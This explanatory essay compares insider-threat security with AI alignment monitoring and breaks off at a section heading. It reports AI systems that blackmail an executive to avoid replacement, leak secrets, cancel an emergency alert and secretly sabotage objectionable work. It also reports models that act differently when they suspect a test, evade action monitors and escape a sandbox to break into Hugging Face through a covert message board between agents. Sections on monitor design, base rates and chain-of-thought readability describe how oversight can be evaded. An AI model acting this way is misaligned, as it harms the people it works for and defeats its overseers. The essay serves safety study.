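In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, took the argument to the US government. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) found that official American definitions of insider risk describe someone who has authorised access and uses it in a way that can damage national security. The definitions do not require malice, because staff can do such harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An agency could therefore treat a model as an insider risk without deciding whether models have intentions.

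Models have an insider's access. The American military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. But most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that vet and monitor staff may not cover models.

Pistillo and colleagues asked agencies, at a minimum, to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously so that they can block misaligned actions, and add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and monitoring. They also wanted agencies to define in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

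The memo goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. As it acknowledges, bad behaviour in an adversarial test does not necessarily mean a model will behave badly in use. A definition that includes unwitting harm would also cover a faulty payroll program, which does not need insider vetting. Insider measures add something to ordinary software testing only if a model can choose a harmful method that nobody gave it.

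### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested whether models would make such a choice. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an AI system that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval.

In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared that outlook. Other emails showed that Kyle was having an affair.

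Nobody told the model to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers tried to make every other option look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that his possible successors agreed with him. The researchers also prompted the model to think through its next steps before acting.

They then separated two possible causes, the threat to replace Alex and the conflict between its goal and the company's. To test the threat alone, they gave Alex no goal and described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. To test the conflict alone, they assured Alex that nobody would replace it, then had a supposed rival company that shared its goal ask for confidential military blueprints. They ran each version 100 times per model, with these results:

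| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaked blueprints, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
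| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In the control versions, which removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, once in 100 runs. Access to a damaging secret was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour. The content of the goal also affected how often it happened. Across eight goals, Claude Opus 4's rate of leaking the blueprints ranged from 2%, when its goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%.

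Explicit rules reduced the harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. The researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information. In the version with both causes, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate fell from 96% to 75%.

The researchers also built a scenario, which they called extremely contrived, where Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and Alex could cancel the emergency alert. They left out models that seemed to misunderstand the situation. Seven of the ten remaining models cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs.

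In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Out of 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the 107 where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the 324 where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Tests might therefore underestimate the danger, but Anthropic cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

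### Was the scenario too contrived?

Anthropic itself listed reasons for caution. Its scenarios forced a choice between failure and harm, which real work rarely does. They also put the important facts close together, so a model might have used the affair because it seemed meant to be used. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said they had tried hundreds of prompts before getting Claude to blackmail anyone.

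The writer nostalgebraist called this approach "deeply, offensively unserious work", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Nostalgebraist's main objection, which a security practitioner might also make, was that the study had no clear threat model. Anthropic had not said what real situation would produce emails like these, or why the model's response would be wrong in that situation.

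Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the study was an existence proof. Anthropic had trained its models not to do such things, even in strange situations, and the study showed a situation in which that training failed although nobody had told the model to misbehave. He thought the model was probably continuing the text as a story of this kind would continue, which might explain the behaviour but did not make it acceptable.

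Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario as an ordinary business decision to switch from Claude to an OpenAI model, and was surprised by the result. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in one of 30 runs, but accepted the change without resistance in only about half. Much of the resistance depended on one line of the instructions, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that line, one of the rewritten versions produced no resistance in ten runs, but Anthropic's original scenario still produced blackmail.

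Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, saw the same weakness in the wider research on scheming (secretly pursuing misaligned goals). Their team at the UK AI Security Institute compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim would learn to talk, studied recordings of their sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. The team asked researchers on scheming to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid describing models as if they had human minds. They wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

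*Agentic Misalignment* meets part of this standard, since it had control conditions and 100 runs of each version. But the line that nostalgebraist removed looks much like a trainer's unconscious cue, and the paper used blackmail partly for effect. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), later said that the aim was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

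Hubinger's defence of the study follows the logic of a security test, in which one working attack shows that a safeguard can fail. By that standard the study succeeded, because it showed that models can choose an insider's methods without instructions from an outsider. The rates in the table are very weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office.

### Retraining and newer models

By May 2026, Anthropic researchers had traced its models' behavior mainly to a gap in training (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI system in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI system in the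 scenario had a name other than Claude.

They first tried training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked as well or better, even though in these the model only advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

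According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less reassuring than the others because, as Kutasov and colleagues disclose, both models had trained on scenarios much like the test. Despite its zero, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

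Sonnet 4.5's score also depended partly on recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure in recent models from six developers. In some simulations, models that had a moral objection to their work secretly undermined it instead of refusing. The researchers were searching for failures, so these results do not show how common such behaviour is either.

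In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case of agentic misalignment, but Lynch and colleagues later pointed to one that came close. After a volunteer maintainer of open-source software rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. None of this shows a lasting hostile goal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, says that no study has demonstrated one in a deployed model.

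### An employee's access and a crowd's numbers

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that AI workers combine the hardest parts of two security problems. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), he contrasts how a company such as Facebook treats its users with how it treats its engineers. Facebook has too many users to watch individually, so it relies on software that gives them very little power. Nothing a user types into a post should ever give them access to another person's private messages.

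Engineers need much broader access, and no fixed set of rules can make it safe. The company has its engineers check each other's work, which is practical because there are relatively few of them. It can also fire an engineer caught testing the defences, or have them arrested, so an insider gets few chances to learn from failed attempts.

An AI system that does an engineer's work may need an engineer's access, yet a company may run more copies of it than there are people who could check them. Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies tended to imagine AI workers as outsiders using a few carefully restricted tools. He doubted that AI workers could do their jobs that way, though he said he was not sure.

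Several people who work in IT disagreed in the comments. One, hmartyb, wrote that AI is a tool like any other form of automation, and that calling it an employee showed a lack of experience with real systems. Another expected a company to get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access.

The commenter dan smith 2 argued that narrow permissions might suit AI better than people. Employers give staff varied work and a view of the whole partly to keep them from getting bored and leaving. An AI system can do one step of a process a thousand times and request permission each time to read particular rows of a database. A systems administrator added that large companies already limit their most trusted staff. For example, the people who run most of a company's systems may have no access to the logs of their own actions.

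Other commenters doubted that companies would accept such limits, since an agent that can do a whole job is cheaper and more useful than one that keeps asking for permission. But human programmers would also work faster with unrestricted access, and most companies still refuse to give it to them.

The argument for narrow permissions is the strongest of these replies. Nobody had seen blackmail in real use by mid-2025, which Lynch attributed to agents' limited permissions. Agents at that time could often read email but not send it, or needed a person's approval to act. This protection depends on how much access companies give their agents, and by 2026 some agents had very broad permissions.

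The claim that AI is only a tool is weaker. One commenter argued that a company can explicitly enforce the alignment of its AI systems, which it cannot do with people. Yet Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs when Anthropic gave it explicit rules. These models were more like employees than scripts in that they looked for a way round their instructions.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

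The first difficulty is motive. Vetting looks for reasons why a person might betray an employer, such as debt, resentment or loyalty to another country. A model has no debts and no family that a foreign spy could threaten. In the experiments, the harmful behaviour came from an assigned goal, a threat of replacement or a moral objection, and perhaps from a tendency to continue the scenario as if it were a story. An employer can control some of these causes directly, for instance by not giving a model one overriding goal. But a background check would not reveal them, and they can appear within a single task.

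Threatening a model with punishment may not work at all. Commenters on Shlegeris's post pointed out that people who behave badly have something to lose, while current AI agents do not. Martin and Mercer suggested deterring outsiders who might recruit a model, but had no way to deter the model itself. A threat could even make matters worse. In Anthropic's experiment, the prospect of replacement was enough to make Opus 4 resort to blackmail in 86% of runs. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for what a model did.

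Identical copies weaken the rule that a second person must approve dangerous actions. Suppose that a reviewer misses a harmful change with probability p, and that a second reviewer misses a change the first has missed with probability q. The chance that both miss it is

p × q.

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful changes get through. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the second may miss nearly everything the first misses, and almost 10% get through. Copies can also share a motive. One commenter noted that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to conspire against you, but would find it much easier if they had the same brain.

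Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different companies to check each other. This should help, but the models are not fully independent. The prompts that the Anthropic researchers developed against Claude also worked on most of the other models.

Dismissal is also harder when agents are copies of one model. A company with 100 programmers can dismiss one who keeps breaking the rules and lose 1% of its workforce. If it runs 100 agents on one model, whatever it does about a fault in that model affects all 100.

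Developers can change a model's character by retraining it, which an employer cannot do with an employee. A successful correction reaches every copy at once. But training may remove only the behaviour that the developer tests for, as partly happened with Sonnet 4.5. A retrained model is also in some ways a new employee, so good results from the previous version do not show that it can be trusted.

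A developer's greatest advantage over an ordinary employer is the ability to inspect a model. It can test the model in thousands of invented crises, read the reasoning it writes and examine the calculations inside it. Researchers have also suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being in an evaluation, which is roughly like making an employee forget that an interview is a test, something no employer could do. However, researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internal calculations well enough to certify that it is trustworthy, and its written reasoning may be misleading. Shlegeris and others therefore plan safeguards on the assumption that a model may resist them.

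## What does each community monitor AI systems for?

Security practitioners monitor computers for signs that someone has broken in or is misusing their access. Alignment researchers monitor AI agents for signs that a model is cheating on its task, deceiving the person who assigned it, or doing something nobody asked for. Both kinds of monitoring can raise far more alerts than people can read, and both involve watching staff and customers.

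### A security operations team at work

Most large organisations have a security operations team that monitors their computers around the clock. The team works from logs, which are records of events such as logins, downloads and network connections. Software gathers the logs in one place and checks them against rules and each user's normal habits. For example, a rule might raise an alert if the same account logs in from two continents within an hour.

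Suppose the software raises an alert at 2 a.m. because Priya's account has downloaded 4,000 customer files. The analyst on duty first triages the alert, deciding within a few minutes whether it needs more work. Priya is an accountant who normally opens about 20 files a day and never works at night, so the analyst passes the case to an investigator. The investigator pieces together the events around the download and finds that somebody logged in from an unfamiliar laptop, using a password Priya had typed into a fake login page the previous afternoon.

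The team then contains the breach by locking the account, ending its open sessions and blocking the address that was receiving the files. Afterwards it works out what the thief took and writes a new rule so that a similar login raises an alert earlier. The team can do all this without knowing what the thief was thinking. If Priya had taken the files herself, her motive would matter to her employer and perhaps to the police, but the team would still begin by locking the account.

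AI developers also monitor their own networks this way. In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed central logging and automatic detection of unusual patterns among its security controls.

### Models that review other models

Ordinary logs can miss much of what alignment researchers look for. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing. The log shows the agent changing a file it had permission to change. A reviewer who also knows the task can see that something is wrong, and the agent's chain of thought may confirm this if it includes a plan to delete the test because the fault was too hard to fix.

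An AI system's reviewer is usually another model. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes four things that overseers can examine: a system's internal activations (the numbers it calculates as it works), its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The piece summarises a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should reveal whether a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy that nobody approved.

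In April, Anthropic was using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to review most of its employees' work with Mythos Preview. One monitor read the agent's output and reasoning, and another also read the prompts. Other software removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. They posted anything strange on the company's internal chat, and staff decided how much effort to spend on it. Staff might undo the action, look for similar ones, add a security measure or change how the company trained its next model.

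| | Security operations | Alignment monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Logins, file access, programs, network traffic | The agent's task, actions and chain of thought, sometimes its activations |
| Question | Has someone broken in, or misused their access? | Is the model doing its task honestly and within its instructions? |
| Who gets the alert | An analyst on shift, then an investigator | Often another model, then a researcher |
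| First response | Lock the account or disconnect the machine | Stop the task, or undo the action afterwards |
| Later response | Repair the weakness and write a new rule | Change the training or the tasks used in it |

A single event can concern both communities. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests of models. In one test of hacking ability, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off an ordinary security alert, so the security team saw an attempt to get into the network where an alignment researcher would see a model cheating on a test.

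Alignment monitoring has also begun to adopt containment. Anthropic used to do most of its monitoring after an agent had finished. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, the company added a classifier that works in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar change that AISI made with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

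### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose that a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it raises

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,010

alerts, of which about ten are real. An alert therefore has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, although the monitor is right about 99% of actions of either kind. The false alarms swamp the real ones because harmless actions are so much more common, which is known as the base-rate problem.

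At five minutes each, checking all the alerts would take about 834 hours a day, enough work for more than 100 people. Each person would find a real case about once every ten working days and spend the rest of the time dismissing false alarms. People who do this for long start to dismiss alerts too quickly, a problem security practitioners call alert fatigue.

A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would add only one real alert every ten days. Reducing false alarms helps far more, and security teams do this partly by combining signals. If the company raised an alert only when two equally accurate monitors both flagged an action, and their errors were independent, it would have about 100 false alarms a day and still catch an average of 9.8 of the ten harmful actions. About one alert in 11 would then be real. Teams also suppress alerts about activity they know to be harmless, and rank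 the rest by the damage they could indicate. Some plant decoys, such as a fake password file that no honest employee has any reason to open, so almost any alert from one is worth investigating.

AI developers put more models between the first alert and the human reader. The main monitor in Anthropic's April assessment flagged about 1% of internal traffic, much as in the example, and the next stage discarded 95% of those flags. The company tested this stage by planting five suspicious transcripts in a day's traffic, and four reached the end. If those figures held in the example, about 500 false alarms and eight real alerts would remain, so about one alert in 64 would be real. Five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate, though. The second stage also discarded flags for two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because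 this stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Real cases can be much rarer than ten in a million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached real systems without permission. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, too many to read by hand, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

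OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar layered system. The layers are, in order, probes that check a model's activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. In March, OpenAI had reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of coding sessions, and none at the highest level, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A safety team and a security incident team reviewed the alerts. The low number could mean either that serious misbehaviour was rare or that the monitor missed it. To tell which, a company has to plant known cases, as Anthropic did, or check a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert.

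Adding human reviewers at the end of the process does not remove the problem. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn, faster than it could check them. It later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

Alignment researchers do have one advantage over security teams, because a single confirmed case can reveal a fault that every copy of the model shares. They may not need to catch every harmful action if the model is likely to try again. Anthropic supports this with a calculation. Suppose that a model has n good opportunities to cause harm and independently takes each one with probability p. The chance that it acts exactly once is

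n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is highest when p = 1/n. Even then it is only 44% for three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as the number grows. So a model that had chosen the best possible rate for acting exactly once would still be more likely to act either never or at least twice, and each further attempt gives the monitor another chance.

The argument fails if the first attempt does irreversible damage, or if the model deliberately avoids repeating itself. It also assumes that the monitor has a fair chance of catching each attempt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had one of its staff attack Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks, and the best strategy got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find and use such weaknesses on its own, but acknowledged that its defences relied significantly on "security by obscurity".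 Security practitioners usually assume that the enemy knows the defence, and by that standard the monitor had not been shown to stop a well-informed model, though it was useful against a careless one.

### Why alignment researchers want to keep reasoning readable

Security teams have never been able to read an intruder's thoughts, but alignment researchers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, for signs that it intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a new but fragile opportunity. The group of 41 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI. They acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and asked developers to preserve it, use it alongside other safety methods, and consider how training and design decisions might affect it.

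The case for trusting the text is strongest on hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does on paper for long division. A harmful plan that needed this much reasoning would therefore have to appear at least partly in the text. On an easy task, the model could carry out a harmful plan without writing anything revealing.

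*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains how developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. They might change the architecture so that models reason in internal numbers instead of words, called latent reasoning, or they might change the rewards used in training. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether models with latent reasoning will replace models that reason in words. The paper proposes two measurements that would give early warning. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer.

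Because of the danger from rewards, an alignment researcher who finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought has a reason not to punish the model for writing it. This may look strange to a security practitioner, because a security team that discovers how an intruder got in uses the discovery to strengthen its defences straight away. Punishment might teach the model not to cheat, but it might only teach it to leave the plan out. The model would then still cheat, and the researcher would no longer have the warning.

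Developers find this rule hard to follow. Anthropic discovered that software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the chain of thought. Partly for this reason, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and rebuilt the system behind them. When it later added real-time monitoring to training, it altered the monitor to reduce models' incentive to learn to evade it.

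By the end of 2026, AISI had evidence that models were becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens the argument from hard tasks, since a model that can do more reasoning internally has less need to write it down. The result covers only mathematics, and the times are estimates of how hard the problems are.

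Experts also disagree on whether monitoring a model's actions alone could replace reading its reasoning, and another AISI test bears on this question. Researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and it refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend toward more undetected escapes would reverse on its own.

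A readable chain of thought can still mislead a monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A model can also give bad reasons that make its conduct look acceptable. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so a monitor that accepted this explanation would have judged the exercise harmless. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

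### Models that suspect a test

Some malicious software stays inactive when it detects that a security analyst is examining it. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty whenever a model recognises an evaluation, because its behaviour there may not show how it acts in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models.

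A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm unless it changes what the model does, so researchers also try to measure that effect. Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

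Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect explanations of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models may have been failing partly because they had guessed wrongly what the testers wanted.

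A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had hardly affected Fable 5.1. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The two findings may also be compatible, because a sentence about measuring behaviour nearly reveals the test's purpose.

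Anthropic's main answer is to rely on monitoring of real work, which it calls "inherently immune" to the problem. This does avoid the mistakes that come from artificial scenarios, but a model could also mistake real work for a test, and its good behaviour may not last once it realises the work is real. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it treated real people as simulated parts of AISI's test. Monitoring of real work also covers few of the rare or extreme situations that worry alignment researchers most. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic listed among the limits of its assessment the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than it believes.

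### The cost in privacy and trust

A monitor that reads an agent's work also reads the prompts of the person using the agent. At Anthropic, that includes prompts from most of the company's staff. An employee might ask an agent for help with a complaint about a manager or with a medical form, and a false alarm could lead a colleague to read the conversation. Staff who expect this may move such questions to a private account on another service, which their employer doesn't monitor.

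AI companies intrude on their customers in a similar way, for several purposes. Anthropic checks users' uploads for child abuse material and handles requests for user data from governments and police. It also tracks people who abuse its models as numbered "Generative Threat Groups", much as security companies label groups of hackers (Anthropic, 2026). This is security work that treats users as the suspects. OpenAI has instead searched users' conversations for evidence of problems with the model. It uses a reasoning model to interpret subtle signs in how people respond, including signs of problems the users themselves had not noticed.

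Many users would probably object less to the second purpose, because it is meant to improve their service, but either way the company reads the same private conversations and learns things that users did not choose to reveal. Looking for suspects also has a base-rate problem, because serious abuse is rare. If a company screens a million customers and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent, it puts about 10,000 innocent people under suspicion. Nearly all the accounts it flags would belong to innocent people, so closing them automatically would mostly punish customers who had done nothing wrong.

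Companies can reduce these harms by removing names before anyone reads a transcript, limiting who may open one, and deleting records after a fixed period. Each measure makes some investigations harder. In August 2026, Anthropic found its fourth incident in transcripts from January, which it could not have searched if it had deleted them after three months. The records are also worth stealing, because the prompts and the agents' actions and reasoning contain customers' secrets and much of a laboratory's unpublished research. The security team therefore has to protect the alignment team's data and decide which alignment researchers may see it.

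## What did the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face show about the two communities?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. To Hugging Face, this was a security breach by an unknown outsider. For OpenAI it was also an alignment failure, because the agents were trying to pass a test in a way the test's instructions prohibited. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but the company did not connect these signs until after the break-in.

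### From a missing file to a break-in

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traced the incident to training runs in May. Many of the agents had no internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server running Artifactory. They shared a login for this server, so one agent could see what another had left there.

On 12 May, an agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes and began leaving their own, which turned the server into a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given them the login. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board.

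In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure its models' full ability. On 26 June, agents in the test gained administrator control of the package server. They used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

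Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working logins for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents combined logins like these with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

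### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an AI system that the company could not identify. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, none of which required knowing which model was responsible or what its goal was.

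Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a recently released Chinese open-weight model. Guardrails meant to prevent misuse had therefore hindered the victim of an attack, while the attacking models ran with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but it did not take the episode as an argument against guardrails.

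The agents were fairly careful with the systems they entered. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of its 17,600 actions failed, and whenever it issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This care is useful evidence for an alignment researcher studying what the agents were trying to do. It mattered less to Hugging Face's security staff, who had to replace every credential the intruder might have copied, whatever its intentions.

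### Who knew what at OpenAI

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn what the messages meant |
| 27 June | A security alert showed something scanning the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
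| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator's control of the package server | They took the server offline, removed the shared login and rebuilt it, and tests resumed two days later |
| 17 July | Staff had read Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents |

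The responders on 27 June had most of the facts, since they had identified both the test and the message board. This alert may have looked harmless because signs of hacking are normal in a test of hacking. But the agents had permission to attack only the programs provided for the test, and they were scanning OpenAI's own research network. Knowing that the activity came from a test was enough to answer the usual security question of whether an outsider had broken in, but not the alignment question of whether the agents were doing what they had been told to do.

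The response on 5 July was competent by ordinary security standards. Staff found the flaw that had given the agents control, closed it and told the server's developer. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not know how important the agents' messages were. The repair closed known ways out but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. When the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

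OpenAI describes the people who saw the activity in May only as "an internal team", and security responders found the message board in June, so the incident does not simply show that alignment staff understood the danger and security staff missed it. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* blamed teams at OpenAI for not raising the alarm in May. The company lacked a clear rule about who should hear of strange behaviour by a model and who should decide whether to stop a test.

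OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the intrusion. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own intruder (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

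### The four causes OpenAI found

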